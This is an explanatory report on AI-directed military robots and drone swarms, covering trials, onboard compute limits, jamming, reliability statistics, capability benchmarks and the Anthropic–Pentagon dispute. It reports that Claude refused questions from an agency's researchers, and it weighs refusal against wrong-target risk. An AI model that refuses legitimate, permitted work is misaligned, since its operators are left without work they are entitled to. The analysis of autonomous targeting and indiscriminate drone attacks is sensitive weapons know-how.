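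### Swarm trials with an operator

Britain has tested a swarm of eight quadcopters. According to УНІАН's *Перша країна світу випробувала повністю автономний рій дронів*, a Ukrainian report based on The Telegraph's account, two scout drones are meant to fly ahead and look for vehicles. When they find some, an operator receives the information and confirms the attack. One armed drone then strikes while the others keep searching. In the demonstration, near Usk in Wales, the drones took off by themselves, scanned a valley containing mock-ups of a tank and armoured personnel carriers, and carried out a simulated strike after the operator confirmed it.

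Under the US directive, a swarm that strikes only the vehicle an operator has approved is semi-autonomous, although the headline of that report calls this one fully autonomous. Janes, the defence publisher, likewise reports from a test on 28 April 2026 that people would decide on any use of lethal force, and its photograph shows pilots standing by. The software searched for vehicles, recognised them and divided up the work by itself, against a column that couldn't hide, jam the drones or shoot back. The developers built the system in four months and had completed more than 200 real flights and hundreds of simulated ones, so progress on this kind of task can be quick.

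Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran the project and tested two versions, one from Saab-owned BlueBear and one from a consortium led by Applied Intuition. The Army has since completed eight weeks of its own experiments with eight drones and plans more in 2026 and 2027. Dstl calls the trials successful and realistic but gives no success rates. The project is also better evidence about aircraft than about ground vehicles. Forces News reports that when a member of parliament asked about progress on land drone swarms, the minister pointed to this project. Dstl says only that the technology could also apply to ground vehicles and boats.

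Other trials have been of a similar size. The UK government's *Successful trial paves the way for improved reconnaissance on Army operations* describes one in which a single person controlled three air and land vehicles that detected and classified threats. In June 2026, British, American and Australian soldiers flew drones over Salisbury Plain. The drones picked out targets in woodland autonomously, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026). Mediafax's *Noul război* reports that up to six flew at a time, scanning areas that people had designated.

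Mediafax also describes a trial that came closer to facing an opponent. In September 2026 the American company Lockheed Martin demonstrated a swarm that forms a barrier in front of attacking drones and is designed to change shape when they change course. Lockheed says the formation kept working when some of its drones temporarily lost their connection. This is the company's own claim, but losing connections is a more useful test than flying in formation undisturbed. However, the swarm's only job was to intercept other drones, which doesn't require deciding whether a person is a combatant.

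A Swedish drone went further than the British swarm in one respect. It chose a target and successfully bombed it, although it relied on a map that people had drawn, according to *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026). If no one approved the target, the drone meets the US definition of an autonomous weapon. How much judgement it needs depends heavily on the map. If the mapped area is a field that contains only enemy vehicles, the drone just has to find one, but if the area includes a village, it also has to know which vehicles to leave alone.

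### One operator for a mixed fleet

US forces are trying to reduce the number of people needed to operate their drones. For all but the most basic tasks, each drone currently needs at least one trained operator to direct it constantly, according to Breaking Defense (2026). In January 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit launched a competition for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would turn a commander's spoken or written order into commands for a group of different machines.

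The competition was still running in November. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that companies compete for up to $100 million in increasingly difficult rounds, with live tests, and drop out if they fail to complete a round. The Pentagon plans to publish results at the end. The competition is evidence that the US military wants an orchestrator but doesn't yet have one.

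Researchers who study human–robot teams have a simple estimate of how many robots one person can handle, which they call the fan-out:

$$F=\frac{t_{\text{alone}}}{t_{\text{attention}}}+1$$

Here $t_{\text{alone}}$ is how long a robot can work acceptably without help, and $t_{\text{attention}}$ is how long the operator needs to help it. If each robot at the bridge can work alone for nine and a half minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one operator can handle 20 robots, and the force needs five operators. If an attack cuts the time alone to two minutes, the fan-out drops to 5 and the force needs 20 operators. An attack is also when operators have the least time to help. An orchestrator could reduce the load by letting the operator deal with groups instead of single robots, but only if its software can resolve the problems within each group.

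The Pentagon's earlier Replicator programme was supposed to deliver thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025. In field exercises, its software frequently failed to identify targets or coordinate fleets, according to Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The programme also struggled to make drones from different companies work together, and one unmanned boat lost control because of a faulty rudder. These reports are more than a year old, and the software has probably improved. But the task was roughly the one the orchestrator is meant to do, with real machines from several manufacturers, and it proved much harder than coordinating eight identical drones.

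The Pentagon doesn't present the orchestrator as a replacement for people. Michael Dodd, then acting deputy director of DIU, said the department's autonomous vehicles "are nothing without the intelligence and experience of the operator". Such a system could still need considerable general ability, because plain-language orders leave much unstated.

### Scout AI's commander model

Most of the systems above use narrow or unspecified software. Scout AI, an American startup, has demonstrated software closer to the commander models in DroneCATS. The software, Fury, ran one ground vehicle and several drones in a closed test in central California. Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* reports that a person entered a command, and a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission. That model delegated parts of the plan to models of around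 10 billion parameters that ran on the vehicle and the drones. These smaller models gave commands to the software that drives and flies the machines. The vehicle drove to a waypoint and released the drones, which found a truck, and one of them destroyed it with explosives.

Scout AI says it retrained large commercial-style models to plan missions and interpret what the machines see. Fury's ability therefore comes from general models, but the finished system is more specialised than Claude or Gemini. The company says in its press release (Scout AI, 2026) that the demonstration used real hardware, with no scripted control and nobody operating the machines manually.

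Jacobs reports that no person intervened during the strike, while *Swarm control*, an article in the trade magazine Uncrewed Systems, says that Fury keeps a human operator in the loop for supervision. Both can be true if someone was watching and chose not to step in, which would usually count as "on the loop". Whether Fury acted as an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition depends instead on whether the original order identified the truck.

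Scout AI's demonstration is the most direct evidence so far that large models can plan a mission for several kinds of robot and have them carry it out on real terrain, including a strike. This is a significant advance over having two small drones read numbers in a room. But the demonstration was a single mission against an unarmed truck, at a place and time the company chose, and the company released the film. DroneCATS, by contrast, reports how often its commanders failed. Scout AI estimated that it needed at least another year of development before deployment.

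Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who also wrote about the myth that a human in the loop is required, thinks the US has to develop such systems to stay competitive. But he told reporters that it is hard to verify that these models behave reliably and securely, when civilian versions sometimes fail at tasks like online shopping. The models are attractive because they can write any plan, but that includes plans nobody thought to test for.

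General-purpose models already help the US military process possible targets in a real war, through a system called Maven. According to an official whom Steckler cites, computer vision raised Maven's output from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and integrating Claude raised it to 5,000. In the war with Iran, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The Maven figures measure how fast staff can process targets, not whether the targets were the right ones, and Steckler argues that the extra speed didn't bring strategic success. People using ordinary weapons did the rest of the work, so the figures aren't evidence that AI can direct robots.

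### Destruction takes less ability than discipline

Choussat (2026) argues that an attacker who doesn't care who gets hurt needs much less capable AI than an army does. In his view, people still fly most drones largely because battlefields are hard for machines, which have to tell camouflaged friends from enemies, see through decoys, avoid defences, and work with other machines that have different jobs. Indiscriminate violence removes most of those requirements. He thinks the technology for it is ready or nearly ready, and that the main obstacles are ethics and the fact that militaries have better uses for their drones.

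Choussat partly infers this from demonstrations of each ability separately, and Replicator shows how much can go wrong when engineers try to combine them. Some caution about his timing is therefore reasonable, but his general point doesn't depend on it. A landmine kills people without recognising anything. An attacker who accepts a high failure rate and doesn't care who is killed doesn't need the reliability that a commander would demand, so the low success rates in earlier tests are little reassurance about this kind of use.

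CSIS says that Russia kept developing and deploying the V2U drone despite civilian casualties. Ukraine, by contrast, kept people deciding whom to attack. A Russian lead in battlefield autonomy could therefore come from a greater tolerance for mistakes rather than from better AI. This is an inference, because nobody has published a comparison of how often each side's software picks the wrong target. Either way, a newly autonomous weapon isn't necessarily progress towards general capability, since a government can make a weapon more autonomous by removing the person who approves its targets, without improving the software.

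Controlling a robot army still takes general ability, despite Choussat's argument, because armies usually want something more specific than destruction. The order at the bridge was to keep it open for a convoy for two days. A force that attacked everything that moved would hit the refugees, the convoy and probably some of its own vehicles. Wrecking the bridge would take far fewer abilities than holding it. RAND's researchers describe a danger that falls between the two, in which hijacked robots attack infrastructure. The attacker would need enough coordination to reach the right places but could be much less careful about what happened there.

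## Computing power, jamming and reliability in the field

A robot army needs AI that keeps working while an enemy attacks its radio links. The most capable general-purpose models run in data centres, so robots need a connection to use them. A model small enough to run on a quadcopter works without a connection but can do less. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a study from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, focuses on this trade-off and predicts that militaries will combine the two approaches.

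Neither small, narrow models nor larger general-purpose ones can yet replace a human drone operator, according to GovAI. The small models react quickly but can't handle many of the complex decisions on a real battlefield. The larger ones can make such decisions, but they haven't shown they can do so reliably when conditions vary, and they are too slow for many fast tasks. GovAI therefore recommends that the US military keep training large numbers of drone pilots for the foreseeable future. It still expects armies to field less reliable autonomous systems where mistakes would do less harm, such as in unarmed roles or in places without civilians or friendly troops.

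### When the link fails

A jammer near the drone has a large advantage over a distant transmitter, because the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the operator is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 1 kilometre away, the jammer's signal arrives 100 times stronger. Engineers can reduce this advantage by using directional antennas, changing frequency, or relaying the signal through other drones. But the link still tends to be worst close to the enemy, where the drone also has the most decisions to make.

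Remote computing also creates a single point of failure. In *Onboard AI* (2023), Miller and Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology point out that if a mobile data centre is destroyed or loses communications, every device that depends on it loses its AI functions. An enemy may also intercept the signals, alter them, or use them to locate nearby soldiers. If one truck on the south bank ran the model for all 100 robots at the bridge, the enemy would have good reason to attack that truck first.

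A lost link does less harm the longer the last order stays useful. In DroneCATS, an order from the commander model expired within about 20 seconds, after which the drone hovered. A wheeled vehicle ordered to block the east approach road might not need another order for hours. Someone must also decide beforehand whether a robot without a link should wait, return or continue. Continuing is risky for an armed vehicle because it would be acting on old information and might not have received an update that the convoy was arriving early.

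Swedish tests show that a narrow system can work well without a communications link. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a drone from the startup Scaleout Systems that flew at about 20 metres per second and searched 30 camera images per second for targets. The software took about 30 milliseconds to process each image, during which the drone moved 0.6 metres. It ran YOLOv8 Nano, a detection model with only about three million parameters, on a cheap computer that hobbyists can buy. A detector like this can find a vehicle but can't interpret an order to keep a bridge open.

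Scaleout also tested two computers on the ground, one at an air base and one in a laboratory. Engineers degraded the laboratory computer's connection and then cut it. The computer kept analysing images at full speed, stored its detections, and sent the most urgent information first when the connection came back. This is a sensible way to handle an outage, but the laboratory test didn't involve flying, finding a position under jamming or deciding whether orders were still valid.

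Another option is to use the general-purpose model only before the robots leave. Several US defence officials want to limit generative AI to translating commands and keep it from controlling how drones behave, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. OpenAI likewise limits its part in that competition to functions such as voice control. A model that only turns an order into a plan could finish before the robots reach the jammed area. But if the robots then found refugees on the bridge, they would have to respond using only narrow software.

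### How large a model can a drone carry?

A model's parameters have to fit in memory. If the model has $N$ parameters and the computer stores each one in $b$ bits, they take up about

$$M=\frac{N\,b}{8}$$

bytes. Developers usually release models at 16 bits per parameter, but engineers can compress them to 4 with some loss of accuracy. A model with 27 billion parameters then needs about 13.5 gigabytes.

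Memory also limits speed. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chip normally has to read all the parameters from memory. If it can read $B$ bytes per second and each token requires $D$ bytes, the highest possible speed in tokens per second is

$$R_{\max}=\frac{B}{D}$$

At 100 gigabytes per second, the 27-billion-parameter model can produce at most about 7 tokens per second. An action of 30 tokens, roughly the length of a short command with coordinates, takes about 4 seconds. A quadcopter flying at 15 metres per second travels about 60 metres in that time.

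These numbers are close to the limits of the Jetson Orin NX, a small Nvidia computer for robots with up to 16 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of about 102 gigabytes per second. GovAI says that Jetsons are the most widely fielded chips for this purpose, including in China and Russia. The same calculation gives these results for models of other sizes, at 4 bits per parameter and 100 gigabytes per second:

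| Parameters | Memory for parameters | Highest speed | 30-token action | 1,000 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1 GB | 100 tokens/s | 0.3 s | 10 s |
| 10 billion | 5 GB | 20 tokens/s | 1.5 s | 50 s |
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 7.4 tokens/s | 4.1 s | 2 min 15 s |
| 100 billion | 50 GB | 2 tokens/s | 15 s | 8 min 20 s |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 0.2 tokens/s | 2 min 30 s | 1 h 23 min |

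The last column matters because much of what recent models can do depends on reasoning at length before they answer. Even if a 27-billion-parameter model fits on the drone, it may not finish reasoning before the drone has to act. The last two rows are hypothetical for the Jetson, since those models don't fit in its memory.

Actual speeds are lower than these limits. The smallest model in DroneCATS has two billion parameters, which take up about 4 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Park and colleagues needed 10.5 gibibytes (11.3 gigabytes) to run it, because a computer also needs memory for the pictures and instructions the model is working with. Thirty tokens took 0.44 seconds on an Nvidia L40S, a data-centre card that can read 864 gigabytes per second. That is about three times the formula's minimum of 0.14 seconds.

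On the Jetson, the formula gives at least 1.2 seconds for the same 30 tokens at 16 bits. If the real time were again three times as long, each action would take almost 4 seconds. Compressing the model would reduce this, and the ratio of real to calculated time may differ on another chip. Park and colleagues say that a model of this size fits in the Jetson's memory, but in their real flights the drone sent pictures and received commands over a radio link. The small model's good results in those flights therefore don't show that it would be as fast on board.

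Some designs partly avoid the speed limit. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. If a model has 100 billion parameters but uses 5 billion at a time, the chip reads about 2.5 gigabytes per token and can produce up to 40 tokens per second. But all 100 billion still have to fit in memory, so this helps a data centre or a large vehicle more than a small drone. Many VLAs also partly avoid the limit by outputting a whole action chunk at once instead of one token at a time.

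The chip also needs electricity. Suppose a quadcopter has an 80 watt-hour battery and uses 200 watts to fly, which gives it 24 minutes in the air. A 25-watt computer would cut this to about 21 minutes. The L40S can draw up to 350 watts, which would cut it to less than 9 minutes, before counting the card's weight. Miller and Lohn report that packaging can make a chip ten times heavier.

They also measured how much accuracy a drone loses by using a smaller model. The largest version of the object detector YOLOv7 scored about 57 per cent on a standard test, while the smallest scored 38.7. The score reflects how many objects the detector finds, how often it is right, and how accurately it marks their position. The smallest version needed a sixtieth of the calculations and could run on a small drone, which the largest could not. These results are from 2023, and both chips and detectors have improved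 since. Small drones still give up some accuracy whenever a larger model is better at the same task.

A wheeled vehicle can carry a much heavier computer and battery than a quadcopter. GovAI expects the most advanced autonomy to appear first on remote computers and on small numbers of large, expensive machines, while cheap drones get less capable models. In Scout AI's demonstration, a large planning model similarly directed smaller ones on the machines. At the bridge, a vehicle could run a commander model for the quadcopters around it. If the vehicle were half a kilometre from a drone and the jammer were a kilometre away, the vehicle's signal would reach the drone four times as strong as the jammer's at equal transmitting power. The enemy could still destroy the vehicle, so the force would need more than one.

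### When today's best models might fit

GovAI estimates that most drones won't be able to carry a model as good as today's best for at least one to three years. GovAI assumes that drones' hardware limits stay as they are and that developers keep getting the same ability from fewer parameters at the present rate.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that rate. If the size needed for a given ability halves every $T$ months, the time to shrink a model from size $N_0$ to size $N_1$ is

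$$t=T\log_2\frac{N_0}{N_1}$$

Suppose a frontier model has one trillion parameters and the drone has room for 27 billion. The model would have to shrink by a factor of 37, or 5.2 halvings. That would take about 21 months at one halving every four months, or about three and a half years at one every eight months. These figures are only illustrative, since the leading American companies generally don't publish the size of their models and past progress in compression may not continue.

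GovAI warns that its estimate covers only when a drone could physically carry a model as good as today's best. To be useful in combat, the model would also have to get better at flying missions and respond faster. Models in data centres will presumably keep improving, so in three years a drone relying on its onboard model might still do much worse than one with a working link to a data centre, and an enemy would still gain something by jamming the link.

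So far, the evidence from Ukraine is mostly about much smaller models. In Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar, a former Ukrainian adviser now at CSIS, says that drone autonomy still falls short of its promise. She describes AI on drones as part of the two sides' contest over radio communications. On this view, a drone can be worth building if it gets through the last few hundred metres of jamming, even if its software understands almost nothing about the mission.

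### Long plans and spare robots

A robot with enough computing power still has to get a long series of decisions right. If each of 100 steps in a plan independently succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the plan succeeds only about 37 per cent of the time. For the plan to succeed 95 per cent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.95 per cent of the time.

It may be easier to teach the robot to recover from its mistakes. Suppose it notices nine out of ten failures and can retry once, again with a 99 per cent chance of success. Each step then succeeds about 99.9 per cent of the time, and the whole plan about 90 per cent. This only works if the robot can undo the mistake and the second attempt has a real chance of success. In METR's software tests, GPT-5 failed some tasks on every attempt, so retrying wouldn't always help.

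A large force can also succeed when many of its robots fail. If $n$ robots each succeed with probability $p$, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least $k$ succeed is

$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

With 100 drones that each succeed 60 per cent of the time, at least 50 succeed in about 98 per cent of missions. This is a strong argument for using many cheap drones, and it means a low success rate for one robot doesn't rule out a useful robot army. The safety margin is small, however. If jamming lowers each drone's success rate from 60 to 50 per cent, the chance of at least 50 successes falls to 54 per cent.

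These figures no longer hold if all the drones run the same model and so fail in the same conditions. Suppose the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time in clear weather but always fails in fog. If fog occurs on a quarter of missions, each drone still succeeds 60 per cent of the time on average. But the force gets its 50 successes in only 75 per cent of missions, because in fog it gets none, even if it sends 1,000 drones.

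Using two different models helps only if the force also has enough spare drones. Suppose half the drones run a second model that always fails in low sunlight rather than fog, and that low sunlight also occurs on a quarter of missions, independently of fog. If the force still has 100 drones, the failure of either model leaves at most 50 working, and some of those will almost certainly fail too. The chance of at least 50 successes therefore falls from 75 to about 56 per cent. If 100 drones run each model, the chance rises to about 94 per cent.

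An enemy can also cause a shared failure on purpose. Once it learns that a certain decoy fools the model, it can use that decoy every night, whereas fog comes and goes at random. If it captures an intact drone with the model on board, it may be able to test decoys against the model itself. A remote model is harder to study this way, but a drone that relies on one is more vulnerable to jamming.

### Hitting the wrong target

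These calculations treat a failure as the loss of one drone. That is reasonable when a drone crashes or never finds its target, but 60 successful strikes don't make up for an attack on a family in a van. Extra drones also make such a mistake more likely. If each armed drone has a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target, independently of the others, a force of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once, and a force of 200 has an 87 per cent chance.

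Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the vehicles it flags if enemies are rare. Suppose 1,000 civilian vehicles and 10 enemy vehicles cross a bridge in a day. A detector that recognises 95 per cent of enemy vehicles and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for enemy ones would flag about 9.5 enemy vehicles and 10 civilian ones, so just over half of the vehicles it flagged would be civilian.

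Requiring two drones to agree before either fires can reduce these mistakes. If their errors were independent, both would mistake the same civilian vehicle for an enemy one only 0.01 per cent of the time. The pair would wrongly flag about one civilian vehicle every ten days, while still recognising about 90 per cent of the enemy ones. But two copies of the same model that see the same van from the same side will probably make the same mistake. Different sensors, different models and a person who can check the picture provide more protection than another identical drone.

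A model's error rate becomes uncertain when its surroundings change. Miller and Lohn cite a test in which object-recognition models did 40 to 45 per cent worse on pictures that reflected real-world conditions than on other benchmarks. In 2023 they judged open-source detectors too unreliable for automatic targeting, even after fine-tuning. Their figures are old, but newer models still have this problem, and a commander can't use an error rate measured in one place to calculate how many civilians are at risk in another.

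### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic made reliability part of its public dispute with the Pentagon. On 26 February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He also said such weapons may prove critical for national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but he said the Pentagon had not accepted.

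The statement gives no error rates, so it is an expert judgement rather than a measurement. The admission is more credible because Anthropic knows its models well and a company that sells AI would normally have a reason to overstate what its product can do. Amodei had other reasons for refusing. He argued that such weapons need oversight and safeguards that don't exist yet, and he objected to mass domestic surveillance mainly because he considers it incompatible with democratic values.

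The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but it didn't claim that Claude was ready to run weapons alone. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that it did not want to use AI "to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to the radio station WFMD. The public disagreement was therefore more about whether a supplier may restrict how the military uses Claude than about what Claude can do.

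President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The government also designated the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, calls the official record behind these actions "slim". In August the court struck down a designation made under a law about sabotage by an "adversary". It also found the government unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

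On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this designation relies on a broader law, which covers risks from "any person" and doesn't require hostile intent. The Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts.

The Pentagon's argument in that case was also about reliability. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that officials feared people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. As evidence, the government said Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that Anthropic later resolved such refusals. A few refusals don't show how often Claude would refuse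 in battle. The concern is still reasonable, because a robot force can fail by ignoring a valid order as well as by attacking the wrong people. Training a model to refuse less often could reduce the risk that it ignores valid orders but increase the risk that it attacks the wrong people.

The case was still open in November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*), and on 18 November the government asked the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reposts an account of the interview, quotes him as saying that the Pentagon doesn't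 use Claude for "war activities". He also said that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, a much wider restriction than the two exceptions in Amodei's statement.

The dispute has little direct effect on which models can run aboard a drone, because Anthropic keeps Claude's parameters private and a robot would need a communications link to use it. Developers who want a general-purpose model on board can use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. GovAI says the best of these come from China, and warns that Chinese models may outperform the American ones available for drones if US companies don't support this use. It suggests that US companies consider giving vetted defence firms access to coding tools with fewer restrictions, though it acknowledges valid safety concerns about speeding up the development of autonomous drones.

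## How researchers test for the capability

Nobody has published a test in which an AI system directs a large, mixed robot force against a capable opponent, so people publicly debating Claude's reliability had no success rate from such a test to cite. Researchers instead test the necessary abilities separately and infer what a complete system could do. That inference can be wrong even if every test is sound, because systems can't always combine abilities that work separately.

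### From the parts to the whole

Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes Drone-Bench, a benchmark that Andon Labs created in consultation with Anthropic. In it, a drone has to find and follow a particular person in an office. Andon Labs split the job into five tasks and had models write software for each one in simulation. The tasks are to build a map of obstacles from video, work out where the drone is on the map, fly between rooms, find the person in the camera image, and follow them.

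Andon Labs tested 15 models from three companies on five tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the reference software on four of them. On the fifth, map-building, the best score was about 47 per cent of the reference. These scores average almost 90 per cent of the reference over the five tasks. But on a real drone, Fable 5 couldn't get from one room to another. Errors in its map led to errors in its position estimates and route, and it flew the drone into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway. It was still better than the reference software at finding and following a person.

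Anthropic argues that separate tests make progress less surprising, since complete flights may suddenly become possible once map-building improves. That is plausible, but a better map could also reveal another problem. In the test of position-finding, for example, the software received images with known camera positions. A good score on that test doesn't show that the software can cope with mistakes made by the rest of the system, as it must in a complete flight.

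Suppose a mission needs $m$ abilities and ability $i$ works in a share $p_i$ of missions. If testers don't know how the failures are related, they can only put limits on the chance that everything works:

$$1-\sum_{i=1}^{m}(1-p_i)\;\le\;P(\text{all work})\;\le\;\min_i p_i$$

If a mission needs six abilities that each work 95 per cent of the time, it will succeed between 70 and 95 per cent of the time. The figure is 70 per cent if no two abilities ever fail on the same mission, and 95 per cent if all six always fail together. These limits apply only if the testers measured every ability the mission needs under mission conditions. If nobody tested whether the system can tell when to call off an attack, for example, the true figure could be much lower.

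### Human baselines and best efforts

A model's success rate is easier to interpret alongside a human one, but the comparison depends on who the humans are and what interface they use. Andon Labs' staff, who are AI experts but not full-time roboticists, wrote the Drone-Bench reference software with help from coding agents. Anthropic says their result is neither the least that unaided people could do nor the best that people and AI could do together. In MissionBench, people's success rate was 14 percentage points higher with a keyboard than with the controls the models used.

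Testers sometimes have to compare models with people who did a different task. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) compares how well models identify where photographs were taken with how well people play an online geography game. The players saw different pictures and could look around in them, while the models got a single still image. For a robot army, the fairest comparison would be with a trained military staff given the same robots, software and time, but this would be expensive because the testers would need the robots and the officers as well as the model.

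Testers also have to decide how hard to try to get a good result from a model. Someone worried about misuse wants to know the best a model can do with skilled help, while a commander wants to know what it usually does. In Drone-Bench, models reached the reference level on four of the five tasks in at least one of ten runs, but Fable 5's average reached it on only three. A model that succeeds in 20 per cent of runs has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

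The best run still matters when a model writes software in advance, because engineers can test ten programs, keep the one that works and copy it onto every robot. A model that makes decisions during a battle doesn't get ten attempts at each one.

The rules of a test can also make a model look less capable than it is. In its weapons tests, Anthropic had models write software to steer a simulated drone to a vehicle that an operator had picked out. Each model got twelve launches per trial and could change its code after each one, and the score counted all twelve. A model that missed four times, fixed its code and then hit the target eight times would score 67 per cent, even though its final program might be much more reliable.

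The software around a model can matter as much as the rules of the test, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. So a low score may mean that the testers gave the model a poor memory or awkward controls. Anthropic suspects that its own privacy restrictions held models back in a test of locating people from their online posts. People building a robot army might not accept such restrictions, so a failure under them is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

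### When a model has seen the answers

A model may also do well because the test was in its training data. The posts in that location test came from a collection that had been public since 2010, so Anthropic checked whether the models remembered it. It gave them only the pseudonyms of 185 users and asked where each one lived. The models' median errors were 800 to 2,000 kilometres, worse than the 677 kilometres from guessing New York City every time. This is good evidence that they hadn't memorised the answers, but it doesn't show how much they had learned from similar material.

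Testers can also make memorising less useful. The distance, height and direction to the target changed with every launch in Anthropic's drone test, and Andon Labs never gave Anthropic access to Drone-Bench. Physical tests are harder to keep unfamiliar. Physical Intelligence found air fryers in π0.7's training data only after searching for them. Similarly, a model that has read about a famous river crossing may plan a very similar one well without being good at planning new ones.

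### Checking a simulator against real robots

Simulated trials are easy to run, but researchers have to check that the results match those on hardware. They usually run several systems in both settings and calculate the correlation between the simulated and real success rates. In 2024 Xuanlin Li and colleagues did this with SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real robot-arm tests, and reported strong correlations, though they compared only about half a dozen control networks. NVIDIA also reports a strong correlation for RoboLab.

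The number of systems limits what such a correlation can show. If $n$ systems give a correlation of $r$, an approximate 95 per cent range for the true correlation is

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh} r \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

A correlation of 0.9 across six systems is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.99. Across 30 systems, the range narrows to 0.80 to 0.95. Running each system more times makes the estimate of its success rate more accurate, but it doesn't increase the number of systems in the correlation.

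A high correlation also doesn't mean that the success rates are the same. If three robots succeed 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time in simulation and 60, 50 and 40 per cent on hardware, the correlation is 1. The simulator ranks the robots correctly but overestimates each success rate by 30 percentage points.

The ranking can also change, as it did in DroneCATS when the fine-tuned Cosmos model overtook Gemini 3.7 Flash on the real drone. A simulator that leaves out the delay of a radio link will favour slow models. Anthropic ran its drone-software tests entirely in simulation. It accepts that nothing replaces hardware tests for software that has to work on a battlefield, but argues that the results still help track progress because stronger models pass tests that weaker ones fail.

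### How many successes are enough?

Suppose a robot completes a task in all of $n$ independent trials. If its true reliability is $p$, the chance of this happening is $p^n$. Testers can rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, any reliability for which that chance is below 5 per cent. The lowest reliability they can't rule out is

$$p_{\min}=0.05^{1/n}$$

Five successes in five trials therefore show only that the robot is at least about 55 per cent reliable:

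| Trials, all successful | Reliability shown |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 14 | 80% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to show 99 per cent reliability from 299 to 473. The testers also have to fix the number of trials beforehand and count every one, because if they start again after each failure, they will eventually get a perfect series from a mediocre robot.

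Trials that resemble one another provide less evidence than the formula assumes. Opus 5's best result in Anthropic's drone test was 80 per cent over 60 simulated launches, but those launches came from only five trials, in each of which the model developed its own code. If there are $m$ launches per trial and the correlation between launches in the same trial is $\rho$, then $n$ launches are worth about

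$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With twelve launches per trial and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the 60 launches are worth only about nine. The plausible range for the true success rate would then be roughly 48 to 95 per cent, instead of 68 to 88.

All these figures apply only to the conditions tested. The 80 per cent rate was for a parked, brightly coloured vehicle in an open field. The rate fell to 47 per cent when the vehicle was moving, and to 8 per cent when its colours also blended into the background. None of the models could consistently handle camouflage, evasion or decoys. Opus 5's average of 20 per cent over all nine settings depends on which settings Anthropic chose, so it doesn't predict how often the software would work in any particular place.

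Testing every condition quickly becomes impractical. With five kinds of machine, four kinds of weather and three levels of jamming, the bridge force has 60 combinations to test. Showing 99 per cent reliability in each would take 299 trials without a failure, or 17,940 in total. If each trial meant holding the bridge for two days, a single force would need 598 days to test one combination. An enemy that adapts makes this worse, because new tactics can lower the success rate after testers have measured it correctly.

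### What the Pentagon requires

US law requires the military to test weapons in the field under realistic combat conditions. For autonomous weapons, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 also requires the Department of Defense to look for unanticipated behaviour, check that the weapon withstands cyberattacks, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. Before the military fields a weapon, the three senior officials who approve it must verify that tests assessed its reliability under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions. They must also verify that someone will monitor it for changes in its surroundings or data that could make it fail.

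The directive sets no numerical pass mark, so it's unclear whether 90 per cent reliability would be enough for the bridge force or whether it would need 99.9. Under the directive, the standard should fit the consequences of an unintended attack, and the Pentagon's research and engineering chief is responsible for overseeing the development of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Some flexibility makes sense, since a drone that intercepts other drones over the sea doesn't need to meet the same standard as an armed vehicle in a village.

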